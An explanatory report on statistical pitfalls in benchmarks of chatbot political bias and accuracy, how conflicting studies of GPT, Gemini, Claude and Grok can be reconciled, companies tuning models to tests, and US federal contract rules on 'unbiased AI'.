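With 3,135 prompts, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points for each model, so each rate has a margin of error of 1.3 points. If the two models' results were unrelated, the margin of error on the gap between them would be 1.9 points, more than twice the gap of 0.8 points.

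Both models answered the same prompts, so the true margin of error is probably smaller. Gemini's lead of 25 prompts would exceed it only if the judge gave the two models different verdicts on fewer than about 160 prompts. Gemini failed about 530 prompts and Claude about 560, so both would have to fail more than 460 of the same prompts. That is unlikely for models from different companies, so these figures are too close to rank either model above the other for neutrality.

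GPT-5.5, at 74.8 per cent, is well behind both. Its lead of 4.7 points over Grok 4.3 also exceeds the margin if the prompts are independent. But some prompts are variants of others, and many probably concern the same events. If allowing for this tripled the margin, as it did for DROP, GPT-5.5's lead would no longer count.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The margins above assume that the AI judge's verdicts are right. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for its mistakes with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Suppose the judge passes a share *q*₁ of the answers that deserve to pass and fails a share *q*₀ of those that deserve to fail. If the true pass rate is *θ*, the judge will report

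*p* = *θq*₁ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*₀)

Solving for *θ* gives the corrected rate:

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

On NewsBench's test answers, *q*₀ and *q*₁ averaged 0.85 for the neutrality judge. If both were 0.85, Gemini's rate would rise from 83.0 per cent to 0.68/0.70, or 97.1 per cent, and Claude's would rise to 96.0 per cent. The gap between them would grow from 0.8 points to 1.1, but its margin of error would grow in the same proportion, so the two models would be no easier to separate.

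The corrected rates are also very uncertain. If *q*₁ were 0.90 and *q*₀ were 0.80, which also average 0.85, Gemini's rate would be 90.0 per cent instead of 97.1. Forum AI estimated the judge's accuracy from only about 160 answers. If 100 of them deserved to pass, the margin on Gemini's corrected rate would be roughly 10 points, compared with 1.3 before the correction. Adding thousands of prompts would hardly reduce that margin, because experts have labelled too few answers. In an example from Lee and colleagues, testers need about 200 labelled answers to get an interval less than 10 points wide, however many answers the judge marks.

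Error rates from a test set may not apply to the main results. Correcting GPT-5.5's false-claim rate of 0.85 per cent with the error rates from the factuality judge's test would give minus 52 per cent, which is impossible, so those error rates don't apply here.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of good answers changes, as long as the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is good. But those errors may also depend on an answer's style or length. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that a judge's bias can change when answers to the same prompts are written differently. A judge's overall accuracy is not a reliable warning either. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested 1,176 transfers of a judge's calibration between subject areas. The change in the judge's accuracy was only weakly related to how badly the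 calibration failed, with a correlation of 0.25 and an interval that included zero.

Using the same correction for every model can't change their order, but that order may be wrong if the judge's error rates differ between models. Suppose NewsBench's judge wrongly failed 10.3 per cent of Claude's neutral answers and 7.7 per cent of Gemini's, and correctly failed 85 per cent of the non-neutral answers from both. Correcting the published rates for these errors would put Claude ahead, by 90 per cent to 88.

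*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that AI judges' accuracy differed widely between answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The paper measures a judge's quality as *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when judging Qwen's answers but only 0.09 when judging Gemma's. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction. Testers should therefore have experts label a sample of each model's answers and check that the judge is about equally accurate on all of them.

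### Uncertain ranks and many comparisons

There is no simple formula for a rank's margin of error, but testers can estimate it by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from their own data. For the MJRC's study, a computer would pick 30 topics at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all. It would then recalculate every chatbot's average and rank, and repeat both steps 10,000 times. For a chatbot that came fourth, the middle 95 per cent of ranks might run from third to fifth, and reporting that range is much more informative than reporting the rank alone.

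The computer has to draw whole topics, with every chatbot's marks on them, because answers on the same topic are related. If the two topics from each country are also related, it should draw whole countries. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used an AI judge to compare reviews of scientific papers, drew whole papers. It also varied the judge's error rates in each round, so its intervals accounted for the judge's mistakes as well as the choice of papers.

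Many published margins of error are too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60 per cent below the correct value. On that basis, a published margin of 2 points should be between 3.3 and 5 points.

Comparing many chatbots at once also produces some differences by chance. Eight chatbots make 28 pairs, and if all eight were equally good, an average of 1.4 pairs would differ by more than their 95 per cent margins. The 15 countries make 105 pairs, so about five would appear to differ on each quality even if there were no real differences between them.

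The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate of 5 per cent by the number of comparisons. For 28 pairs, it would raise the MJRC's estimated margin from 0.22 to about 0.38. Grok's lead over ChatGPT would still count, but not its lead over Gemini. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, offers two less strict methods. Like Bonferroni, Holm's method limits the chance of any false finding, but it misses fewer real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of reported findings that are false. The library applies the chosen method to every pair, including those that a tester might prefer not to report. A reader who decided before seeing the results to compare only Grok and Gemini can use the ordinary margin.

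Press coverage of the health test that BMJ Future Health described ranked the chatbots without accounting for margins of error. Each of the five chatbots got 50 questions in February 2025, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. The Independent's *We are AI experts* (2026) reported that Grok did worst, with problems in 58 per cent of its answers, followed by ChatGPT (52 per cent) and Meta AI (50 per cent). Those percentages are 29, 26 and 25 answers out of 50. The gap between Grok and Meta AI is 8 percentage points, but its margin of error would be about 20 points if the chatbots' results were unrelated.

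The medical information service epocrates reported that the chatbots did not differ significantly overall, although Grok gave more highly problematic answers than expected. Five chatbots and three grades of answer give 15 counts, any of which could look unusual by chance, so Grok's result is fairly weak evidence against it.

Testers can check their whole procedure by entering the same chatbot twice under different names. *A Calibrated Instrument* includes such a test, using two samples from one model. If ChatGPT's two entries differ by 0.2 points, a 0.2-point lead over Perplexity means very little.

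A gap inside the margin doesn't show that two chatbots are equally good, either. With a margin of 0.22, the MJRC's results are compatible with anything from a lead of 0.29 for ChatGPT to a lead of 0.15 for Perplexity. Testers can call two chatbots equal only if they decided in advance how large a gap would matter to users, and every difference in the interval is smaller than that. If a gap of 0.2 would matter, the MJRC's 30 topics are too few to tell whether ChatGPT and Perplexity are equally good.

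## Why published comparisons disagree, and what they can show

Grok came first of eight chatbots when Dragomir and colleagues rated them for the MJRC, but last of four models when Wilde and colleagues tested them for NewsBench. Gemini had by far the most flawed answers in the EBU's study, but came second in the MJRC's ratings and gave the most balanced answers in Schaul's test for the Washington Post. Schaul also found that GPT-5.5's answers mostly argued for the left, but GPT's texts were mostly neutral in the Swedish study led by Chalmers.

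The table shows how four well-known chatbots, or the models behind them, did in each test. Model versions are in brackets, and a dash marks a missing result.

| Test and date | Tested through | Measure | GPT | Gemini | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MJRC, 2025 | Free chatbots, versions not published | Average mark out of 5 for four qualities | 4.10 | 4.35 | Probably 3.8 to 4.0 | 4.59 |
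| EBU, May–June 2025 | Free chatbots | Answers with a significant issue | 36% (GPT-4o) | 76% (2.5 Flash) | – | – |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Automated test of models | Even-handedness on paired prompts | 89% (GPT-5) | 97% (2.5 Pro) | 95% (Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5) | 96% (Grok 4) |
| Phan and colleagues, 2026 | Automated test of models | Even-handedness on Anthropic's prompts | 90% (GPT-5.5) | 91% (3.1 Pro) | – | 53% (Grok 4.3) |
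| PARETO, 2026 | Models with minimal instructions | Liberals' approval minus conservatives', on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.12 (GPT-5.4) | 0.07 (3 Flash) | 0.06 (Opus 4.6) | 0.01 (Grok 4.1) |
| NewsBench, May 2026 | API, high reasoning effort, search on | Answers that passed for neutrality; for factuality | 75%; 91% (GPT-5.5) | 83%; 75% (3.1 Pro) | 82%; 59% (Opus 4.7) | 70%; 57% (Grok 4.3) |
| Washington Post, June 2026 | API, 30-word limit | Answers with arguments from both sides | 17% (GPT-5.5) | 93% (3.1 Pro) | 57% (Opus 4.8) | – (Grok 4.3) |
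| Chalmers, 2026 | Models | Position of texts on Swedish issues | Mostly neutral | Near the middle | Near the middle | Apart from the others on migration, crime and gender |

GPT-5.5 appears in three rows. It scored 90 per cent for even-handedness and passed NewsBench's neutrality test 75 per cent of the time, but it gave both sides in only 17 per cent of its answers to the Post. The version was the same each time, so most of the differences must come from the questions and the scoring.

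### Why Grok came first and last

The MJRC's raters used Grok in 2025, and Forum AI tested Grok 4.3 in May 2026. The evidence is fairly strong that a change of model between those dates made Grok less even-handed. On Anthropic's paired prompts, Grok 4 scored 96 per cent in November 2025, according to *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"*. Grok 4.3 scored 53 per cent when Phan and colleagues ran the test in 2026. The two runs may have differed in other ways, such as the choice of AI judge, but this is unlikely to explain a fall of 43 points, because GPT's score rose by one point between them and Gemini's fell by six. Grok 4.3 also did much worse than Grok 4.1 Fast in Phan and colleagues' own test.

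Grok's poor factuality score has more to do with how the two studies treated detail. Dragomir and colleagues report that Grok and Gemini gave clearer descriptions of Japan's changing coalitions and fuller accounts of drug use in Romania, while raters' notes on weaker answers included "fewer dates and actors". In NewsBench, each extra date is another chance to fail, and Grok made the most claims per answer. Its detail therefore probably raised its score with Dragomir's raters and lowered it in NewsBench. The MJRC's experts may also have missed small errors that a claim checker would have found, but nobody has run the answers they rated through one.

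The choice of questions probably matters too. The MJRC's 15 countries do not include the United States, while NewsBench measures lean only on the American left-right scale and includes loaded prompts. A chatbot that takes sides on American voter ID laws could easily describe the dispute over a female emperor in Japan neutrally. In the Swedish study, Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender, which make up only a small part of the MJRC's list. Confirming this explanation would require putting both sets of questions to the same version of Grok.

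Even the American tests gave opposite results for Grok 4.3, which leaned right in NewsBench but left in Schaul's test a few weeks later. In the PARETO study, the earlier Grok 4.1's lean varied by issue, so a different mix of issues could reverse Grok's overall lean.

Forum AI's use of the API is a less likely reason for the poor result, because high reasoning effort should have helped Grok. The website could still be more cautious than the API. In Convovo's election test, the API recommended a candidate but the Grok app declined to. No published test has scored Grok's answers from both the website and the API on the MJRC's four qualities, so the size of any effect is unknown.

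Rivalry between companies doesn't explain much either. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make NewsBench's AI judges, compete with Google as well as xAI, yet Google's Gemini did well. The MJRC apparently didn't use blind scoring, which could have helped Grok, but the published results don't show whether it did.

### Gemini's missing links

Gemini did badly in the EBU's study almost entirely because of its sourcing, which neither the MJRC nor the Post scored. The second column below leaves sourcing out. It shows the total number of significant faults in accuracy, in separating opinion from fact and in context, based on the counts in the appendix to the EBU's report. These criteria are the closest to the MJRC's factuality, neutrality and balance. An answer with faults in two of them counts twice.

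| Free chatbot, 2025 | Accuracy, opinion and context faults per 100 answers (EBU) | Sourcing faults per 100 answers (EBU) | Overall average (MJRC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 32 | 15 | 4.03 |
| Gemini | 33 | 72 | 4.35 |
| ChatGPT | 37 | 24 | 4.10 |
| Copilot | 48 | 15 | Probably 3.8 to 4.0 |

Most of the contradiction disappears when sourcing is excluded. Gemini is then level with Perplexity at the top, and Copilot is last of the four in both studies. The studies still disagree about Perplexity, which the MJRC placed slightly behind ChatGPT, but that gap is too small to be meaningful.

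The MJRC's raters may well have used the same Gemini model that the EBU tested, because the EBU lists Gemini 2.5 Flash as the free default both during its test and on 16 October 2025. A change of version therefore isn't needed to explain Gemini's results in these two studies. Dislike of Google is also an unlikely explanation, because the broadcasters' journalists didn't know which chatbot had written each answer.

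It is less clear why Gemini's sourcing was so bad. The EBU suspects its own opening request to use the broadcaster's material. However, the BBC's testers made the same kind of request and found significant sourcing faults in 47 per cent of Gemini's answers, compared with 72 per cent across all the broadcasters. The request may have caused some of the faults, but something else must explain why they were so much more common outside the BBC. Asking the same questions with and without the request would show how much it matters.

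NewsBench's source score doesn't account for missing sources or citations that don't support the claim, which were Gemini's two main faults in 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro's good score therefore doesn't show that Google has fixed them.

Gemini's balance also looks less exceptional outside the Post's test, where it gave both sides in 93 per cent of its answers, according to The Decoder. In the PARETO study, liberals approved of Gemini 3 Flash's answers more than conservatives did, by about the same margin as for Claude. But that study used a smaller Gemini model, and its readers may have reacted to the wording or the strength of the arguments as well as to whether both sides appeared.

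### GPT and the effect of the questions

The LessWrong essay directly tested the most likely explanation for GPT's result. In its repeat of the Post's test, removing the instructions lowered the share of left-only answers to 34 per cent, so the instructions caused more than half of the original result.

The Swedish result may differ because the political centre is further left in Sweden than in the United States. A Danish study suggests that the method matters too. Researchers gave several models a candidate test from the 2022 Danish election, and most came out centrist or left of centre (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers*, 2026). When asked whom to vote for, all the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties. Danish and Swedish politics are fairly similar, so a quiz and a direct question about voting may reveal a lean that writing tasks do not. This is only a plausible guess,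 because the two studies may also have used different versions of the chatbots.

The choice of questions can even change how well chatbots as a whole appear to perform. Three months after Forum AI reported that 90 per cent of election answers were flawed, NPR reported that chatbots had done "surprisingly well" on 30 questions about foreign propaganda. One question concerned a false claim by Kremlin-aligned outlets that Ukraine had damaged a historic monastery; Russia had shelled it. A chatbot can reject a single well-known falsehood and still get a detail wrong, or cite a poor source, in a long answer about an election.

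### What a good comparison can establish

A saved answer is enough to prove that a particular version made a particular mistake. In one of the EBU's examples, Copilot said that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. In the NewsBench answers, Claude attributed remarks about campaigning to Raúl Grijalva, an Arizona congressman who, according to Statement, had never made them and had died months earlier. A company can fix such faults whether or not it accepts the ranking.

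A comparison can also establish large gaps between products on the questions tested. Gemini had three times as many sourcing faults as ChatGPT in the EBU's test, and changing a few questions or journalists would not have reversed their order.

Findings are strongest when studies with different weaknesses agree. A reporter sorted arguments for the Post, thousands of Americans rated answers for PARETO, and AI judges applied experts' rules for NewsBench. All three found that GPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left or pleased liberals more. The reporter may have misjudged some arguments and the AI judges may all make the same mistakes, but these errors are unlikely to explain all three results. The studies give no common estimate of how strong the lean is, because a share of answers can't be converted into a gap in approval.

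Several studies also show that chatbots do worse on events that are still developing. In the EBU's test, the hardest questions included ones about American tariffs and the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. Statement reports that the models tested for NewsBench made errors in 27 per cent of answers about the economy, prices and tariffs, and in 45 per cent of answers about Iran and war powers. Users have good reason to check answers about a current war more carefully, whichever chatbot they use.

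### What the scores leave open

A chatbot that does well in these tests isn't necessarily good in general. The MJRC chose 30 sensitive civic topics, and none of the studies in the table tested whether a model can write software or explain a tax form. Dragomir and colleagues describe their scores as "a snapshot, not a fixed property of any given brand".

The scores also don't show why a model leans one way. Schaul lists possible causes: the text a company collects for training, the workers it pays to say which answers are better, and the instructions it writes. Any of these could produce the same slanted answer. To separate them, researchers would need access to the model at different stages of training, which outside testers rarely have.

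Asking a chatbot to explain its own results doesn't help, because the explanation is another answer that someone would have to check. When Statement asked Grok about its errors, Grok suggested, perhaps correctly, that drawing heavily on posts from X might cause some of them. Statement put its questions to the chatbots, so the replies don't tell readers what the companies think.

The studies in the table scored replies to single requests, and Dragomir and colleagues warn that their study doesn't show how chatbots behave in long conversations. The Post also tested models without personalisation, so its results may not describe what a user with years of saved preferences receives. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that the company would try to make ChatGPT's default as neutral as possible, but that the solution was to let users personalise it because people mean different things by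 "neutral".

Ratings also don't measure how an answer affects its readers. Stray and colleagues cite experiments in which language models changed people's political attitudes, in one case without any attempt to persuade. To measure these effects, researchers have to randomly assign people different answers and compare their opinions afterwards. A strongly slanted answer may have no effect on someone who ignores it, and a slight omission could matter if millions of people read it. According to Schaul, few Americans use AI directly to understand politics, but nearly half use it for news at least occasionally.

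Finally, a score is a poor guide to how a chatbot will perform next month. The EBU acknowledged that updates since its test might have improved the chatbots, though it thought the free versions had changed less than the paid ones. Grok's results on Anthropic's prompts show that readers can't assume improvement.

### Tuning for the test

Companies can train their models for published tests, and they have a reason to. Stray and colleagues write that AI companies responded to the White House's 2025 demand for neutral AI by tuning their models against neutrality tests. Some of this work began earlier. According to the eWeek article *Anthropic*, the company has been training Claude since early 2024 to describe political views accurately enough that people who hold them would agree with the description.

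Tuning is useful when a higher score requires a better answer. If Google trained Gemini to link every claim to a page that supports it, Gemini would do better in the EBU's test and readers could check its answers. But under several rubrics, a company could raise its score without improving its answers. It could do better in the Post's test by adding one argument from each side to every answer, even on a question with only one defensible side. It could raise its factuality pass rate in NewsBench by making answers shorter, and its tone marks in the MJRC's ratings by making answers blander.

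A score that gives no credit for "I don't know" can also encourage companies to build chatbots that guess. The EBU cites OpenAI researchers who argue that training and testing reward a guess more than an admission of uncertainty. It also cites NewsGuard's finding that chatbots declined to answer 31 per cent of its prompts in August 2024 and none in August 2025, while false information became more common. Chatbots had gained web search in the meantime, so the drop in refusals may not be the only reason for the increase in false information.

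Anthropic's paired prompts are public, but there is no clear sign yet that companies have tuned their chatbots to score well on them. GPT scored about the same in 2026 as in 2025, and Gemini and Grok scored lower. This is weak evidence against tuning, because Gemini had little room to improve and the companies may have preferred to work on their own tests.

Testers can make tuning harder by changing the questions. Forum AI's monthly refresh is a good defence, but it also keeps its neutrality rules secret, so outsiders can't check them. Keeping the questions secret doesn't fully protect them, because anyone who tests a model through an API sends them to the company that made it. A reasonable compromise is to publish the rules and last month's questions, then compare scores on old and new questions of equal difficulty. If a model improves only on the old ones, its maker has probably trained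 on them.

### Scores in government contracts

In the United States, a company could now lose a government contract because of a poor result. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set two "unbiased AI principles" for language models that federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

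*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the head of the White House budget office, explains how agencies should apply the order. They must include the principles in new contracts for language models and should add them to existing contracts where practicable. Sellers must provide some basic documents and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies that want more evidence can ask for the seller's own bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. The memo does not name a benchmark or set a pass mark. It lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

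Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism seems justified, because a company can choose the test that suits it. For example, OpenAI could cite GPT-5.5's 90 per cent for even-handedness and omit the Post's result. Wilde and colleagues also argue that AI companies are poorly placed to evaluate their own products, though Forum AI would profit from demand for outside tests.

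The General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency, has since written its own contract clause. Its June 2026 draft required contractors to "ensure" that their models followed the principles (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The government could test the models without warning, and could keep its benchmarks secret unless it took action against the contractor. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to the draft, including to the principles (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, FedScoop).

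The final clause, effective from 19 October 2026, is milder. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and that most references to the principles have gone. But the government may still run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time. A GSA spokesperson said the changes reflected the agency's collaboration with commenters. According to the law firm Wiley, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause covers language models the government buys but not those contractors use only internally. A formal rulemaking process is still to follow.

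Existing tests are too weak to establish on their own whether a company has broken these rules. The order forbids partisan judgements that developers build in intentionally, and a score for lean can't show whether the lean was intended or is a side effect of the training text. Any pass mark would also be arbitrary. All four models would pass NewsBench's neutrality test if the mark were 70 per cent, but at 75 per cent GPT-5.5 would fail by 0.2 percentage points, when its margin of error is about 1.5 points even before allowing for the judge's mistakes.

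A model's score may not describe the product an agency uses, either. Agencies often buy a model inside other software, with extra instructions and documents. API tests are closer to this than tests of free chatbots are, but added instructions can still change the result. In the PARETO study, one instruction removed most of GPT-5.4's lean. An agency should therefore test the finished tool on the work its staff will do. Vought himself notes that truthfulness matters more than neutrality in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

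The tests are better suited to detecting change. Under the GSA's clause, contractors must report within seven days any material change that materially increases bias or makes a model less truthful. An agency could check for such changes by running the same questions, with the same judge and settings, before and after each update. It could notice a fall as large as the one between Grok 4 and Grok 4.3 without defining perfect neutrality. Its staff could then read the changed answers and ask the company to explain them.
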